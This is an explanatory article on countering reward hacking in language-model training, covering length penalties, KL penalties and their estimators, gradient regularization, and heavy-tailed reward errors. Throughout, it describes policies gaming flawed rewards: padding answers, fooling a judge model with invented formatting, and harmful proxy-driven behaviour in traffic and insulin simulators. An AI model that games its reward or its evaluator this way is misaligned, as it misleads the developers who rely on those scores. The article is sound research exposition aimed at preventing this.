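# Offsetting one known flaw with another in AI training

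## What it means to offset one flaw with another

In AI training, offsetting means adding one bias on purpose to counter another that developers know about and leave in place. For example, if a scoring system favors long answers, developers can leave it unchanged and subtract points for length. Other offsets penalize a model for drifting away from an earlier version of itself, or keep estimates of value deliberately low where data are scarce. Adding an offset is usually easier than removing the flaw at its source. How well it works depends on how closely the added bias matches the original, and on how training acts on any mismatch.

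### Training on a reward

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response, and researchers call a model viewed this way a *policy*. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces responses, a procedure gives each one a score (the *reward*), and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

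Nobody has a formula for scoring how helpful an answer is, so in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) developers start from comparisons. Raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers then train a second model, the *reward model*, to score the chosen response above the rejected one. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers one response depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%, and if one response scores a point higher, the chance that a rater prefers it is about 73%. In mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the reward model with *verifiable rewards*, which come from an automatic check, such as comparing the response with a known answer or running a software test.

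Either kind of score is a stand-in for what the developers want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls what the developers want the *true reward* and the number that training maximizes the *proxy reward*. Even a verifiable reward is a proxy, since a lucky guess can earn the same score as a sound derivation. *Reward hacking* occurs when training raises the proxy reward in ways that do not raise the true reward, or that lower it. Early in training, the two rewards tend to rise together. With more training, the policy moves toward responses unlike those the reward model learned from, where the two rewards are less closely related.

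The standard example is answer length. Raters often find complex answers hard to judge and take length as a sign of thoroughness. The reward model learns this preference, and the policy learns to pad its answers with repetition, elaborate formatting and empty phrases. This tendency is called *verbosity bias*.

### Repair, restraint and opposition

Developers who know about such a flaw can try to repair it by removing its cause. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee generate new pairs of responses designed to separate content quality from wordiness, so that a reward model can learn the difference. This kind of repair needs new data and a correct diagnosis.

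Developers can also leave the reward unchanged and limit how far training can exploit it. They can stop training early or add a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a fixed earlier model. Neither method requires knowing which flaw the policy would have found.

Developers can also add an opposing bias, such as a length penalty that lowers a response's score as it gets longer. This is offsetting in the strict sense, and it requires knowing the flaw, or at least its direction.

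Many methods both limit optimization and oppose one bias with another. A KL penalty is subtracted from the reward and biases the policy toward the earlier model, whether or not that model was right. Pessimism, which means estimating rewards too low where data are scarce, counters overestimation and also keeps the policy out of the regions where the estimates are worst. Wang and colleagues group both with the methods that restrain optimization. They warn that restraint does not make an unreliable reward reliable, and that a reshaped reward can still fail under strong enough optimization.

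### A flat penalty on an uneven flaw

Even a well-measured offset can go wrong. Suppose a reward model gives responses 0.8 points too many per 100 tokens on factual questions and 0.2 points too many on how-to questions. Half the prompts are of each kind, so the average excess is 0.5 points per 100 tokens, and the developers subtract that amount from every response's score. Responses to factual questions still get 0.3 points too many per 100 tokens, and responses to how-to questions now get 0.3 points too few.

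The average error is now zero, but the reward model still gives 0.3 points too many per 100 tokens on factual questions and now gives 0.3 too few on how-to questions.

Training exploits both errors because it compares responses to the same prompt, not averages across prompts. Suppose 100 tokens of filler lower a factual answer's true reward by 0.1 points. The proxy reward changes by −0.1 + 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.2, so training favors the filler. Now suppose a how-to answer contains a 100-token safety step that adds 0.2 points of value for the reader. Cutting the step removes that 0.2 and another 0.2 of undeserved credit, but avoids a penalty of 0.5. The proxy reward rises by 0.1, so training favors the cut. In general, training favors adding filler to factual answers if it does less than 0.3 points of harm per 100 tokens, and favors cutting passages from how-to answers if they add less than 0.3 points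 of value per 100 tokens.

The penalty has still reduced the typical size of the error from 0.5 to 0.3, and factual answers now have much less to gain from padding. But how-to answers, which were overrated by 0.2, are now underrated by 0.3. The zero average also depends on the mix of prompts. If factual questions come to make up 80% of them, the average error will rise to +0.18 without any change in the reward model.

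Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, found a similar pattern in real reward models. Their uncorrected model agreed with human choices on 62.2% of comparisons. Agreement fell to 59.1% with an existing correction that rebalanced the training data, and to 57.9% with another that separated length from quality inside the model. Both corrections suppressed the influence of length regardless of the prompt. A version that adjusted the weight given to length according to the prompt reached 63.2%.

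The gain over no correction is only one point, but the losses from uniform correction are larger, and they carried over into training. With GPT-4o as judge, the policy trained on the 57.9% model won 28% of comparisons with the uncorrected policy and lost 31%, with the rest ties, while the policy trained on the prompt-dependent model won 37% and lost 28%. Neither uniform correction was strictly a penalty, and rebalancing the data is closer to a repair, but a repair can also overcorrect if it treats all length as undeserved.

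### Shrinkage, a bias that provably helps

Statisticians met the idea of a useful bias in the 1950s. Suppose someone measures ten unrelated quantities once each, and every measurement carries random, bell-curve noise with a variance of 1. The obvious estimate of each quantity is its own measurement, which is right on average. Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean*, proved that with three or more quantities another method always has a lower expected total squared error. In 1961 James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, gave an explicit formula for one: multiply every measurement by

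1 − (p − 2)/S,

where p is the number of quantities and S is the sum of the squared measurements.

The formula works because noise makes the measurements, as a group, lie too far from zero. Each one is unbiased, but noise adds p to S on average, and shrinking them all toward zero counters the excess. With ten quantities and S = 20, the factor is 1 − 8/20 = 0.6, so a measurement of 3 becomes an estimate of 1.8. With S = 400, the factor is 0.98 and the estimates barely differ from the measurements. The raw measurements have an expected total squared error of 10 whatever the true values are. Shrinking reduces this to 2 when all the true values are zero, and the error approaches but never reaches 10 as they move away from zero. The guarantee applies only to the total, so the estimate of a quantity far from the others can be worse than its raw measurement.

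Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Variance*, applied the same technique to training with verifiable rewards. In such training, the policy typically attempts each question several times, and each attempt's score is compared with a baseline, an estimate of how well the policy usually does on that question. With four attempts per question the estimate is noisy, so Zeng and colleagues mix the question's own average with the average of all questions in the batch. The weight on the batch average is close to v/(s + v), where v is the noise in a single question's average and s is how much the questions really differ in difficulty. If v is 0.04 and s is 0.06, the weight is 0.4. If a question's other attempts all succeeded and the batch succeeds half the time, the baseline is then 0.8 instead of the question's own average of 1.0.

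The training update is unbiased even though the baseline is biased, because the baseline for each attempt is calculated without that attempt. On mathematics problems, the method gave steadier updates and better results than the usual per-question average.

A length penalty lacks the two properties that make shrinkage dependable. Shrinkage is scaled to the measured noise, whereas a flat penalty stays at 0.5 wherever it applies. Shrinkage also deals with quantities that do not react to the estimate, but a policy in training moves toward whatever error the offset has left.

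### The theory of the second best

In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster studied economies in which the best outcome requires several conditions to hold together. They proved that if one condition cannot be met, meeting the others is generally no longer the best policy, even if it is still possible. *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best* (Gradoz, 2025) recounts Lancaster's own example, which has three sectors: a competitive one, a monopoly that nobody can change, and a monopoly that the government regulates. The textbook rule would set the regulated price equal to the cost of producing one more unit, but with the other monopoly in place, the best regulated price is generally higher.

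Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, gives a numerical example of a similar case. Consumers value three goods equally. The first is untaxed, and the second carries a 100% tax that cannot be removed. The best tax on the third good is then about 26%, and abolishing any existing tax on it of less than 61% makes people worse off. The fixed tax shifts purchases from the second good to the other two. A tax on the third shifts some of those purchases back to the second but others to the first, so the best rate is well below 100%.

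Lipsey adds that if there are only two goods, taxing both at the same rate exactly restores their correct relative price. A third, untaxed good makes an exact correction impossible. The flat length penalty has the same problem, because it has only one adjustable number to correct two errors of different sizes.

Even the direction of the best offset can depend on details. Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, revisits the example of a small country that makes one good and imports two, with a fixed duty on one of the imports. The best duty on the other import may be higher or lower than the fixed one, or even a subsidy, depending on which goods people use together and which they substitute for one another.

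*The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* separates the theorem's mathematical model from its economic interpretation and extends the model to other domains. For training, the theorem's most practical consequence is that removing one distortion can do harm while another remains. Suppose, in the invented example, that better labels remove the whole 0.8 overrating on factual questions but the 0.5 penalty remains. The error on those questions goes from +0.3 to −0.5, so the training signal is worse even though the reward model has improved.

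This does not justify adding distortions freely. Critics pointed out early that the theorem does not apply where two parts of an economy do not affect each other. Lipsey agrees, but says he knows of few demonstrated cases. Another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, argued in 1977 that policymakers who cannot tell in which direction the second best lies should follow the textbook rule. Lipsey replies that Ng's assumptions favor keeping whatever arrangement already exists, because if losses grow faster the further one moves from the optimum, a step in a random direction does harm on average from any starting point. Developers who do not know the sign of a flaw are in the same position, so trying to offset it would do harm on average.

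### Three questions for any offset

An offset may act on the flaw itself or only on something correlated with it. The flaw in the example is credit for words that add nothing, but the penalty acts on the number of tokens, so it also discourages a needed safety step. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) argues that surface features such as length, expressed confidence and agreement with the user are correlated with one another and each carry some information about quality, so a penalty on one can shift the training pressure onto the others. In the paper's experiments, a length penalty shortened a small model's answers as intended, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

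Offsets differ in whether their size follows the size of the flaw. James and Stein's factor adjusts to the flaw, weakening as the measurements give less reason to shrink, while a flat penalty stays the same however large the flaw is. Bu and colleagues' prompt-dependent weighting falls between these, because the model has to learn from limited data how much length should matter for each prompt, and it can learn this wrongly.

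An offset that works on the data used to measure a bias may not work on the responses the model writes after training. Developers usually measure a bias on a fixed set of responses, called audit data. A common correction for length bias estimates how much the score rises with length across that set and subtracts the estimated effect. As Lamparth and colleagues point out, the remaining effect on the same set is then zero by construction, so checking for length bias there will always show that the correction worked. Suppose the audit answers are all 300 tokens or shorter, and the reward model overrates length by 0.8 points per 100 tokens in that range and by 1.2 beyond it. A penalty of 0.8 points per 100 tokens removes the bias on the audit data, but a policy that learns to write past 300 tokens still gains 0.4 points for each additional 100 tokens.

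## How a KL penalty limits reward hacking

A KL penalty lowers the policy's reward for any departure from a fixed earlier model, called the reference policy. Unlike a length penalty, it does not require measuring a particular bias, but it discourages improvements as well as hacks.

### The objective and its solution

With a KL penalty, training maximizes

average proxy reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference),

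where β is the strength of the penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. For each response, take the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference policy's probability, then average over the responses that the policy writes. The divergence is zero if the two models agree, and large if the policy often writes what the reference policy almost never would.

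The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form:

new probability = reference probability × exp(reward/β) ÷ Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that any policy's score on the objective equals β × log Z minus β times the policy's divergence from this distribution. A divergence is never negative and is zero only for identical distributions, so every other policy scores lower.

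Suppose a prompt has three possible responses: a plain answer, a better answer and a hack that the reward model badly overrates.

| | Plain answer | Best answer | Hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Reference probability | 70% | 29% | 1% |
| After training, β = 4 | 63% | 34% | 3% |
| After training, β = 2 | 54% | 37% | 9% |
| After training, β = 1 | 24% | 27% | 50% |

At β = 2, the three products are 0.70 × e^0.5 = 1.15, 0.29 × e^1 = 0.79 and 0.01 × e^3 = 0.20. They add up to 2.14, so the hack's probability is 0.20/2.14, or 9%. With no penalty, the policy would always choose the hack. At β = 1, the hack's probability stops rising at 50%, where the penalty for each hack is log(0.50/0.01) = 3.9 points. This leaves the hack with a net reward of 2.1, the same as the other two responses, so the policy gains nothing by shifting further.

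Raising β from 2 to 4 cuts the hack's share from 9% to 3%, but it also cuts the best answer's share from 37% to 34%, and no value of β raises the best answer above 37%. The penalty divides every difference in reward by β, so it shrinks the best answer's deserved 1-point lead over the plain answer along with the hack's undeserved lead. If the hack is really worth 0 and the other scores are correct, the average true reward is 1.28 before training, 0.77 at β = 1, 1.27 at β = 2 and 1.30 at β = 4. Repairing the reward model so that it scored the hack at 0 would help much more, giving the best answer 53% at β = 1 and raising the average true reward to 1.53.

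### The reference policy as a prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley interpreted the formula differently in *RL with KL Penalties Is Better Viewed as Bayesian Inference* (2022). Bayesian inference multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by how well that possibility fits the evidence, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The KL-penalized solution has the same structure. The reference policy is the prior, exp(reward/β) takes the place of the fit to the evidence, and the trained policy is the result.

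On this reading, β sets how much weight the reward carries as evidence. Halving β squares exp(reward/β), which is equivalent to counting the same evidence twice. The offset should work when the prior contains information that the evidence lacks. The prior in the example does, because the reference policy rarely writes the hack. A prior would give little protection against a hack that the reference policy already writes often.

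### The over-optimization curves of 2022

To test whether the penalty works, researchers need to know the true reward, but human judgments are expensive to collect throughout training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a substitute for the true reward. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They optimized policies against the proxies and scored the results with both the proxy and gold models.

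They optimized in two ways: by reinforcement learning, and by best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. In both cases the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted the gold score:

- best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

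Here a reflects the early gains and b reflects how quickly they turn into losses. With invented values of a = 0.6 and b = 0.1, the best-of-n curve peaks at a gain of 0.9 when d = 3 (a divergence of 9). The gain falls back to zero at d = 6. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so gold scores fell more gently. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

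Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the policy settle earlier on the same curve, much as stopping the run early would have done. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, so they left it out of their other experiments. They warned that the result might be sensitive to training settings. Lambert states in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, that a stronger penalty reduces over-optimization at a given divergence, but Gao and colleagues found that it widened the gap between proxy and gold scores.

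Later evidence suggests that the penalty is not always equivalent to early stopping. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained chat models with and without a penalty and stopped every run early, based on its win rate during training. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's final win rate against a set of standard responses was 27.6% with the penalty and 21.7% without it.

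### Adaptive β and the size of the budget

Developers cannot predict from a fixed β alone how far the policy will move, because that also depends on the scale of the rewards. With an adaptive β, they choose a target divergence instead. After each batch, the training program measures the divergence, then raises β slightly if the divergence is above the target and lowers β if it is below. With a target of 10, for example, the program might raise β by 2% after measuring a divergence of 12.

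Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, relate the target to the amount of preference data. In their mathematical model, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√(the smaller of K and log M),

where K is the allowed divergence and M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model. The comparisons carry information about at most 2M responses, and the best of N random draws from a bell curve lies only about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average. The allowed divergence should therefore grow with log M. A smaller budget wastes data, and a larger one invites over-optimization. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises log M from 6.9 to 11.5, which supports a gain only about 29% larger.

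To test this, Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). For their smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, against 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact form. They used best-of-n sampling and direct reweighting by exp(reward/β) rather than training policies. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so the result shows how a target should grow with data but not what it should be for a particular run.

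### Biased ways of estimating the penalty

Nobody can calculate the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy exactly, because that would require adding up every possible response. Training programs estimate it from the responses the policy writes, usually token by token. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) compares two common estimates, K1 and K3. If r is the reference policy's probability divided by the policy's, K1 is −log r and K3 is r − 1 − log r.

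The K1 and K3 estimates of the KL divergence are both correct on average. Suppose the policy gives each of two tokens a probability of 50%, and the reference policy gives them 25% and 75%. K1 is 0.69 for the first token and −0.41 for the second, while K3 is 0.19 for the first and 0.09 for the second. Both average 0.14, the true divergence, but K3 varies less, which is why many developers prefer it.

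Training, however, follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model improves the objective most. An estimate that is right on average can still give the wrong gradient, depending on where the program puts it. The program can subtract the estimate from the reward, so that responses with a high estimate become less likely. It can also add the estimate to the loss, the quantity that the training algorithm minimizes directly. Shah and colleagues tested all four combinations on mathematics problems:

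| Estimate | Where it goes | Gradient correct on average? | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Yes | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | No | Sometimes unstable |
| K3 | Reward | No | Collapsed |
| K3 | Loss | No | Stable |

K1 in the loss has an average gradient of zero, because probabilities always add up to 1, so it adds only noise and does not act as a penalty, however large β is. GRPO, a widely used algorithm that scores several responses to each prompt against one another, made K3 in the loss popular. In this position, K3 acts as a different penalty, which averages over what the reference policy would write instead of what the policy writes.

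The K3 penalty in the loss was stable but less effective than the K1 penalty in the reward. With β = 0.05, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with K1 in the reward scored 6% higher, in relative terms, on mathematics tests than one trained with K3 in the loss, and 19% higher on science questions outside its training. For a Llama model, the gains were 16% and 4%. A comparison of "KL penalties" may therefore involve different offsets.

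### Moving the reference policy and avoiding sharp peaks

A fixed reference policy eventually holds back a policy that has improved on it. One remedy is to reset the reference policy to the current policy at intervals, which in theory has the same effect as weakening the penalty. Each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(reward/β), so two rounds at β = 4 lead to the same optimum as one round at β = 2. In the example, the hack's probability would rise from 3% after one round to 9% after two and 50% after four.

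Ackermann and colleagues found that resets do better than this calculation suggests. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts and judged the summaries with a gold reward model. For a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, resets raised the win rate against a set of standard summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed β did as well. Resets didn't help a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose win rate was 82.5% before and 82.0% after.

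One explanation concerns the shape of the reward around the trained policy. A hack often sits on a sharp peak in the reward, where a small change in the response, such as odd formatting, changes the score a great deal. If each round of training continues after the reward has leveled off, the policy drifts toward flatter regions. Measurements during training showed that the proxy reward model was also more accurate in those regions.

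This suggested a more direct method, gradient regularization, which subtracts a multiple of the squared size of the gradient from the objective. The policy then avoids places where the reward changes steeply. Ackermann and colleagues used it without a KL penalty and obtained these results with Qwen models:

| | Chat, 3B (win rate) | Math, AI judge, 1.5B (accuracy) | Math, automatic check, 1.5B (accuracy) | Math, automatic check, 0.5B (accuracy) |
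|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.3% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 3.0% |
| Neither method | 44.2% | 1.9% | 72.9% | 52.1% |
| KL penalty | 52.8% | 55.5% | 72.4% | 44.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 59.2% | 67.8% | 75.7% | 56.2% |

In the mathematics runs where a small language model judged the answers, unrestrained policies learned to fool it with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. The KL penalty and gradient regularization both prevented the worst of this. Gradient regularization, however, does nothing against a hack on a broad, flat peak in the reward, and could even favor one. Ackermann and colleagues did not see this happen, but they tested only models of up to 3 billion parameters.

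### Why an entropy bonus is not a substitute

Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability. An entropy bonus also stops the policy from putting all its probability on one response, and it doesn't require developers to run a reference policy. But the optimal policy is then proportional to exp(reward/β) alone, as if the reference policy gave every response the same probability. In the example with three responses, the hack would get 60% at a strength of 4, compared with 3% under the KL penalty.

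Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus when training Pythia models of three sizes to summarize posts. At a learning rate where the KL penalty kept training stable, every model with the bonus over-optimized. A learning rate ten times lower stabilized the smallest and largest models, but the smallest trained equally well without the bonus. The middle model, with 2.8 billion parameters, failed at every setting they tried.

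They attribute the failure to the lack of a restoring force. As the policy drifts, a KL penalty grows and pulls it back, whereas an entropy bonus gives larger rewards to responses the policy is less likely to write. Consistent with this explanation, reversing the sign of the bonus prevented the failure in the smallest model, though not in the 2.8-billion-parameter one. They ran each setting only once, so some of the differences between sizes may be due to chance.

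### Dropping the penalty for verifiable rewards

An automatic check of a final answer, unlike a learned reward model, does not become less reliable as the policy moves away from familiar responses. One of the main reasons for the KL penalty therefore disappears, while its drawback remains. The results with an automatic check in the table above fit this argument. The penalty made almost no difference for the larger model and lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%.

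Several open projects drew this conclusion in 2025 and dropped the penalty. They included DAPO and Dr. GRPO, two revisions of GRPO, and Open-Reasoner-Zero, which trained reasoning models directly from base models. As Dymetman summarizes the argument, the penalty is too conservative for long step-by-step reasoning, where a successful policy may need to move far from its starting point.

Dymetman points out that the KL penalty also helped preserve a variety of correct answers. If every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong answer 0, a policy that always gives the same correct answer earns as much reward as one that gives many different correct answers. The penalty favors the policy that keeps the reference policy's mix of correct answers. Keeping this mix matters because training with such rewards often makes the first attempt more accurate but reduces the chance that at least one of many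 attempts succeeds.

A very weak penalty may not preserve that variety either. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of being correct by exp(1/β). If the reference policy is right 20% of the time, β = 0.5 raises this to 65% and β = 0.28 to 90%. Real models cannot reach the ideal solution exactly and must trade accuracy against variety. Dymetman compares a policy that is correct 93% of the time and keeps the original mix of correct answers with one that is correct 98% of the time but gives a single answer 88% of the time. With these numbers, the second policy scores higher on the objective whenever β is below about 0.06.

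Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, tested a range of KL penalty strengths (β) on a real model. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model without a penalty until its score on a test from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) was about to fall, although its training reward was still rising. They then added the penalty and continued training from that peak, using the peak model as the reference policy. With β at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, the penalty only delayed the fall. With β at 1, the score neither fell nor improved. Two ways of estimating the penalty gave the same pattern, so a biased estimate is unlikely to be the cause.

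A KL penalty delays reward hacking but doesn't prevent it, because KL divergence averages only over the responses the policy writes. Abandoning good responses therefore adds little to the penalty. In the earlier example, a policy that always gave the best answer would have a divergence of only log(1/0.29) = 1.24, so at β = 0.1 its penalty would be 0.12 points.

Huang and colleagues propose ARMOR, which replaces the KL penalty with examples. Each group of responses used for an update includes one correct response from the reference policy, and the algorithm optimizes a mixture of the reference policy and the policy being trained. On the 2025 AIME, which they did not use to select their models, accuracy rose from 15.2% to 18.1% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 28.1% to 34.5% for an 8-billion-parameter model. With a different underlying algorithm, gains were smaller and general knowledge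 scores fell slightly.

### What large training runs do

Whether developers use a KL penalty now depends on the kind of reward. Lambert writes in *Regularization*, another chapter of the same textbook, that most RLHF implementations still used one as of 2026. With verifiable rewards, practice varies across the 2025 reports on large models. Huang and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1 kept a penalty with β = 0.001. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams dropped the penalty, while the Kimi team kept it to stabilize training.

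Apart from limiting reward hacking, a KL penalty can also stabilize training. Large runs often save time by learning from responses written by slightly outdated copies of the policy. Shah and colleagues found that this kind of training could become unstable without a penalty, and that a β of only 0.005 stabilized it as long as the program used K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss.

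## Where the KL penalty fails

Developers who rely on a KL penalty to limit reward hacking assume that a small divergence leaves little room for undeserved reward, that similar action probabilities lead to similar results, and that the reference policy rarely hacks. Each assumption can be false, and in some cases no value of β helps.

### Rare errors of enormous size

KL divergence reflects how often a policy departs from the reference policy, but not how much reward it earns when it does. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. They examine the case where the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential function as t grows.

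Suppose errors above t have a probability of 1/t² under the reference policy. An error above one million then has a probability of one in a trillion. Now suppose a new policy makes such an error once in 100,000 responses and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. This adds at least 1,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 10 points to the expected proxy reward. The divergence is only about

0.00001 × (log 10,000,000 − 1) = 0.00015 nats,

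where 10,000,000 is the factor by which the error's probability has risen, and a nat is the unit of divergence when the logarithms are natural. At β = 1, the policy pays 0.00015 points for a gain of 10. The other 99,999 responses are no better than before.

Larger, rarer errors can raise the proxy reward just as much with even less divergence. An error above one billion, made once in 100 million responses, also adds at least 10 points, but the divergence is nearly 700 times smaller. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies combine an arbitrarily high expected proxy reward with an arbitrarily small divergence. Raising β does not rule out these policies. In the formula for the ideal policy, Z becomes infinite, so no best policy exists. If the true reward is not heavy-tailed, it stays close to its starting value as the divergence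 shrinks. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Light-tailed errors behave very differently. If they are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, raising the average error by 10 points requires a KL divergence of at least 50 nats.

The theorem proves that these policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed β, the reward and the divergence are more likely to both keep growing, in which case the true reward may grow too. They are more worried about a fixed divergence budget, which is what an adaptive β enforces. A policy can use that budget to write better responses or to hack more often. Once each hack gets a huge reward, better responses add almost nothing to the total, so training pushes the policy to use the budget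 for hacks.

Replacing the KL penalty with a simple cutoff does not solve the problem. Suppose developers keep only responses that score above some threshold, and the errors in the scores are heavy-tailed and independent of the true reward. If the true reward has a sufficiently thinner tail than the error, a very high score almost always comes from a huge error, not from good quality combined with a moderate error. As the threshold rises, the average true reward of the responses they keep therefore falls back to the reference policy's average.

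### Light tails, independent errors and capped rewards

Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit if the true reward and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit. Suppose the true reward and the error each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Weighting responses by exp(reward/β) then raises the average of each by 1/β. At β = 0.5, the proxy reward rises by 4 points, 2 of which come from the true reward. If the error's standard deviation were 2, the true reward would still rise by 2 points, but that would be only a fifth of the proxy gain.

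Independence between error and quality is a strong assumption. Suppose the reward model scores very good and very bad responses exactly, but its scores for mediocre responses vary widely around the correct value. The error averages zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores still go to mediocre responses with large positive errors, and selecting for high scores eventually brings no gain in true reward. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some dependence between error and quality explains why gold scores fell in the experiments of Gao and colleagues.

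To look for heavy tails, the researchers tested two open reward models of the time, a 1.4-billion-parameter model built on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. The Pythia model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens roughly followed a bell curve. So did Starling's scores for 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model, although its scores for random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling scored as highly as possible. The Llama model would almost never write the best one, so a policy that used it in 1% of responses would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from the Llama model, while its average reward would rise by less than 0.03 points.

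These tests suggest that heavy-tailed errors are unlikely in the two models, but the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and other reward models may differ. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty cannot by itself explain why RLHF works despite flawed rewards.

Capping the reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart. If rewards span a range of 10 points, a divergence of 0.00015 nats can raise the expected reward by at most 10 × √(0.00015/2), or about 0.09 points. Verifiable rewards of 0 or 1 are already capped. But a cap can do harm when the true reward is heavy-tailed. For example, an agent that trades stocks should account for very large gains and losses, and a capped reward gives it no incentive to do so.

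### Small changes that add up

A penalty on action probabilities can also be small when the results are disastrous. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) observe that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true reward in familiar behavior. They define a *correlated proxy* as one that has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward over the situations a base policy encounters and the actions it takes. The base policy plays the same role as the reference policy in RLHF. Under their definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

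One of their test cases is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars move among human drivers. The true reward measures commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two correlate in ordinary driving, but a policy trained on speed alone blocks the on-ramps, so cars on the highway move freely while those on the ramps wait indefinitely.

In a simulator of diabetes patients, the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A trained policy can give slightly less insulin at each step than the base policy would. Its action probabilities stay close to the base policy's, but the patients' glucose levels drift far outside the healthy range.

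Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this problem is general with the following example. The true and proxy rewards are always +1 or −1. In three-quarters of runs they agree, whatever the policy does. The remaining quarter start in a good state, where the true reward is +1 and the proxy is −1. The policy can move to a bad state, where the signs are reversed, and cannot return. The correlation between the rewards is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

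Suppose runs last 1,000 steps on average, and the base policy has a 0.1% chance per step of moving from the good state to the bad one. In the runs where the rewards disagree, it spends about half its time in each state. A policy that raises the chance to 0.2% spends about two-thirds of its time in those runs in the bad state. Averaged over all runs, the proxy reward rises by 0.083 per step and the true reward falls by the same amount. At β = 1, the KL penalty is only 0.00003 per step. A stronger penalty would stop this policy, but with longer runs and smaller changes, a penalty of any strength can fail in the same way. The proof also covers a wide family of other divergences between action probabilities.

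### Penalizing the states a policy visits

Laidlaw and colleagues propose comparing how much time the two policies spend in each state and on each action there. They call these shares of time the policy's *occupancy measure*. To measure the difference they use the chi-squared (χ²) divergence: square each of the new policy's shares, divide by the base policy's share, add up the results and subtract 1. Their main theorem is

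true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)),

with each gain measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. If the expression in brackets is positive, the true reward has certainly improved. In the example, χ² is 0.028, so the square root is 0.144. This exceeds the proxy gain of 0.083, so an objective with this penalty rejects the harmful policy. A better proxy needs less restraint: the factor √(1 − r²) is 0.87 when r is 0.5 and 0.44 when r is 0.9.

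The χ² divergence also responds much more strongly to rare events. If a state becomes 1,000 times more common, KL divergence weights it by log 1,000, or 6.9, whereas χ² weights it by 1,000. For the once-in-100,000 error above one million, the KL divergence was 0.00015 and the χ² divergence would be 100. The theorem does not apply there, because it requires the proxy reward to have a finite standard deviation, but the penalty for the hack would at least no longer be negligible. Kwa and colleagues point out that applying a KL penalty to visited states instead of actions does not have this advantage.

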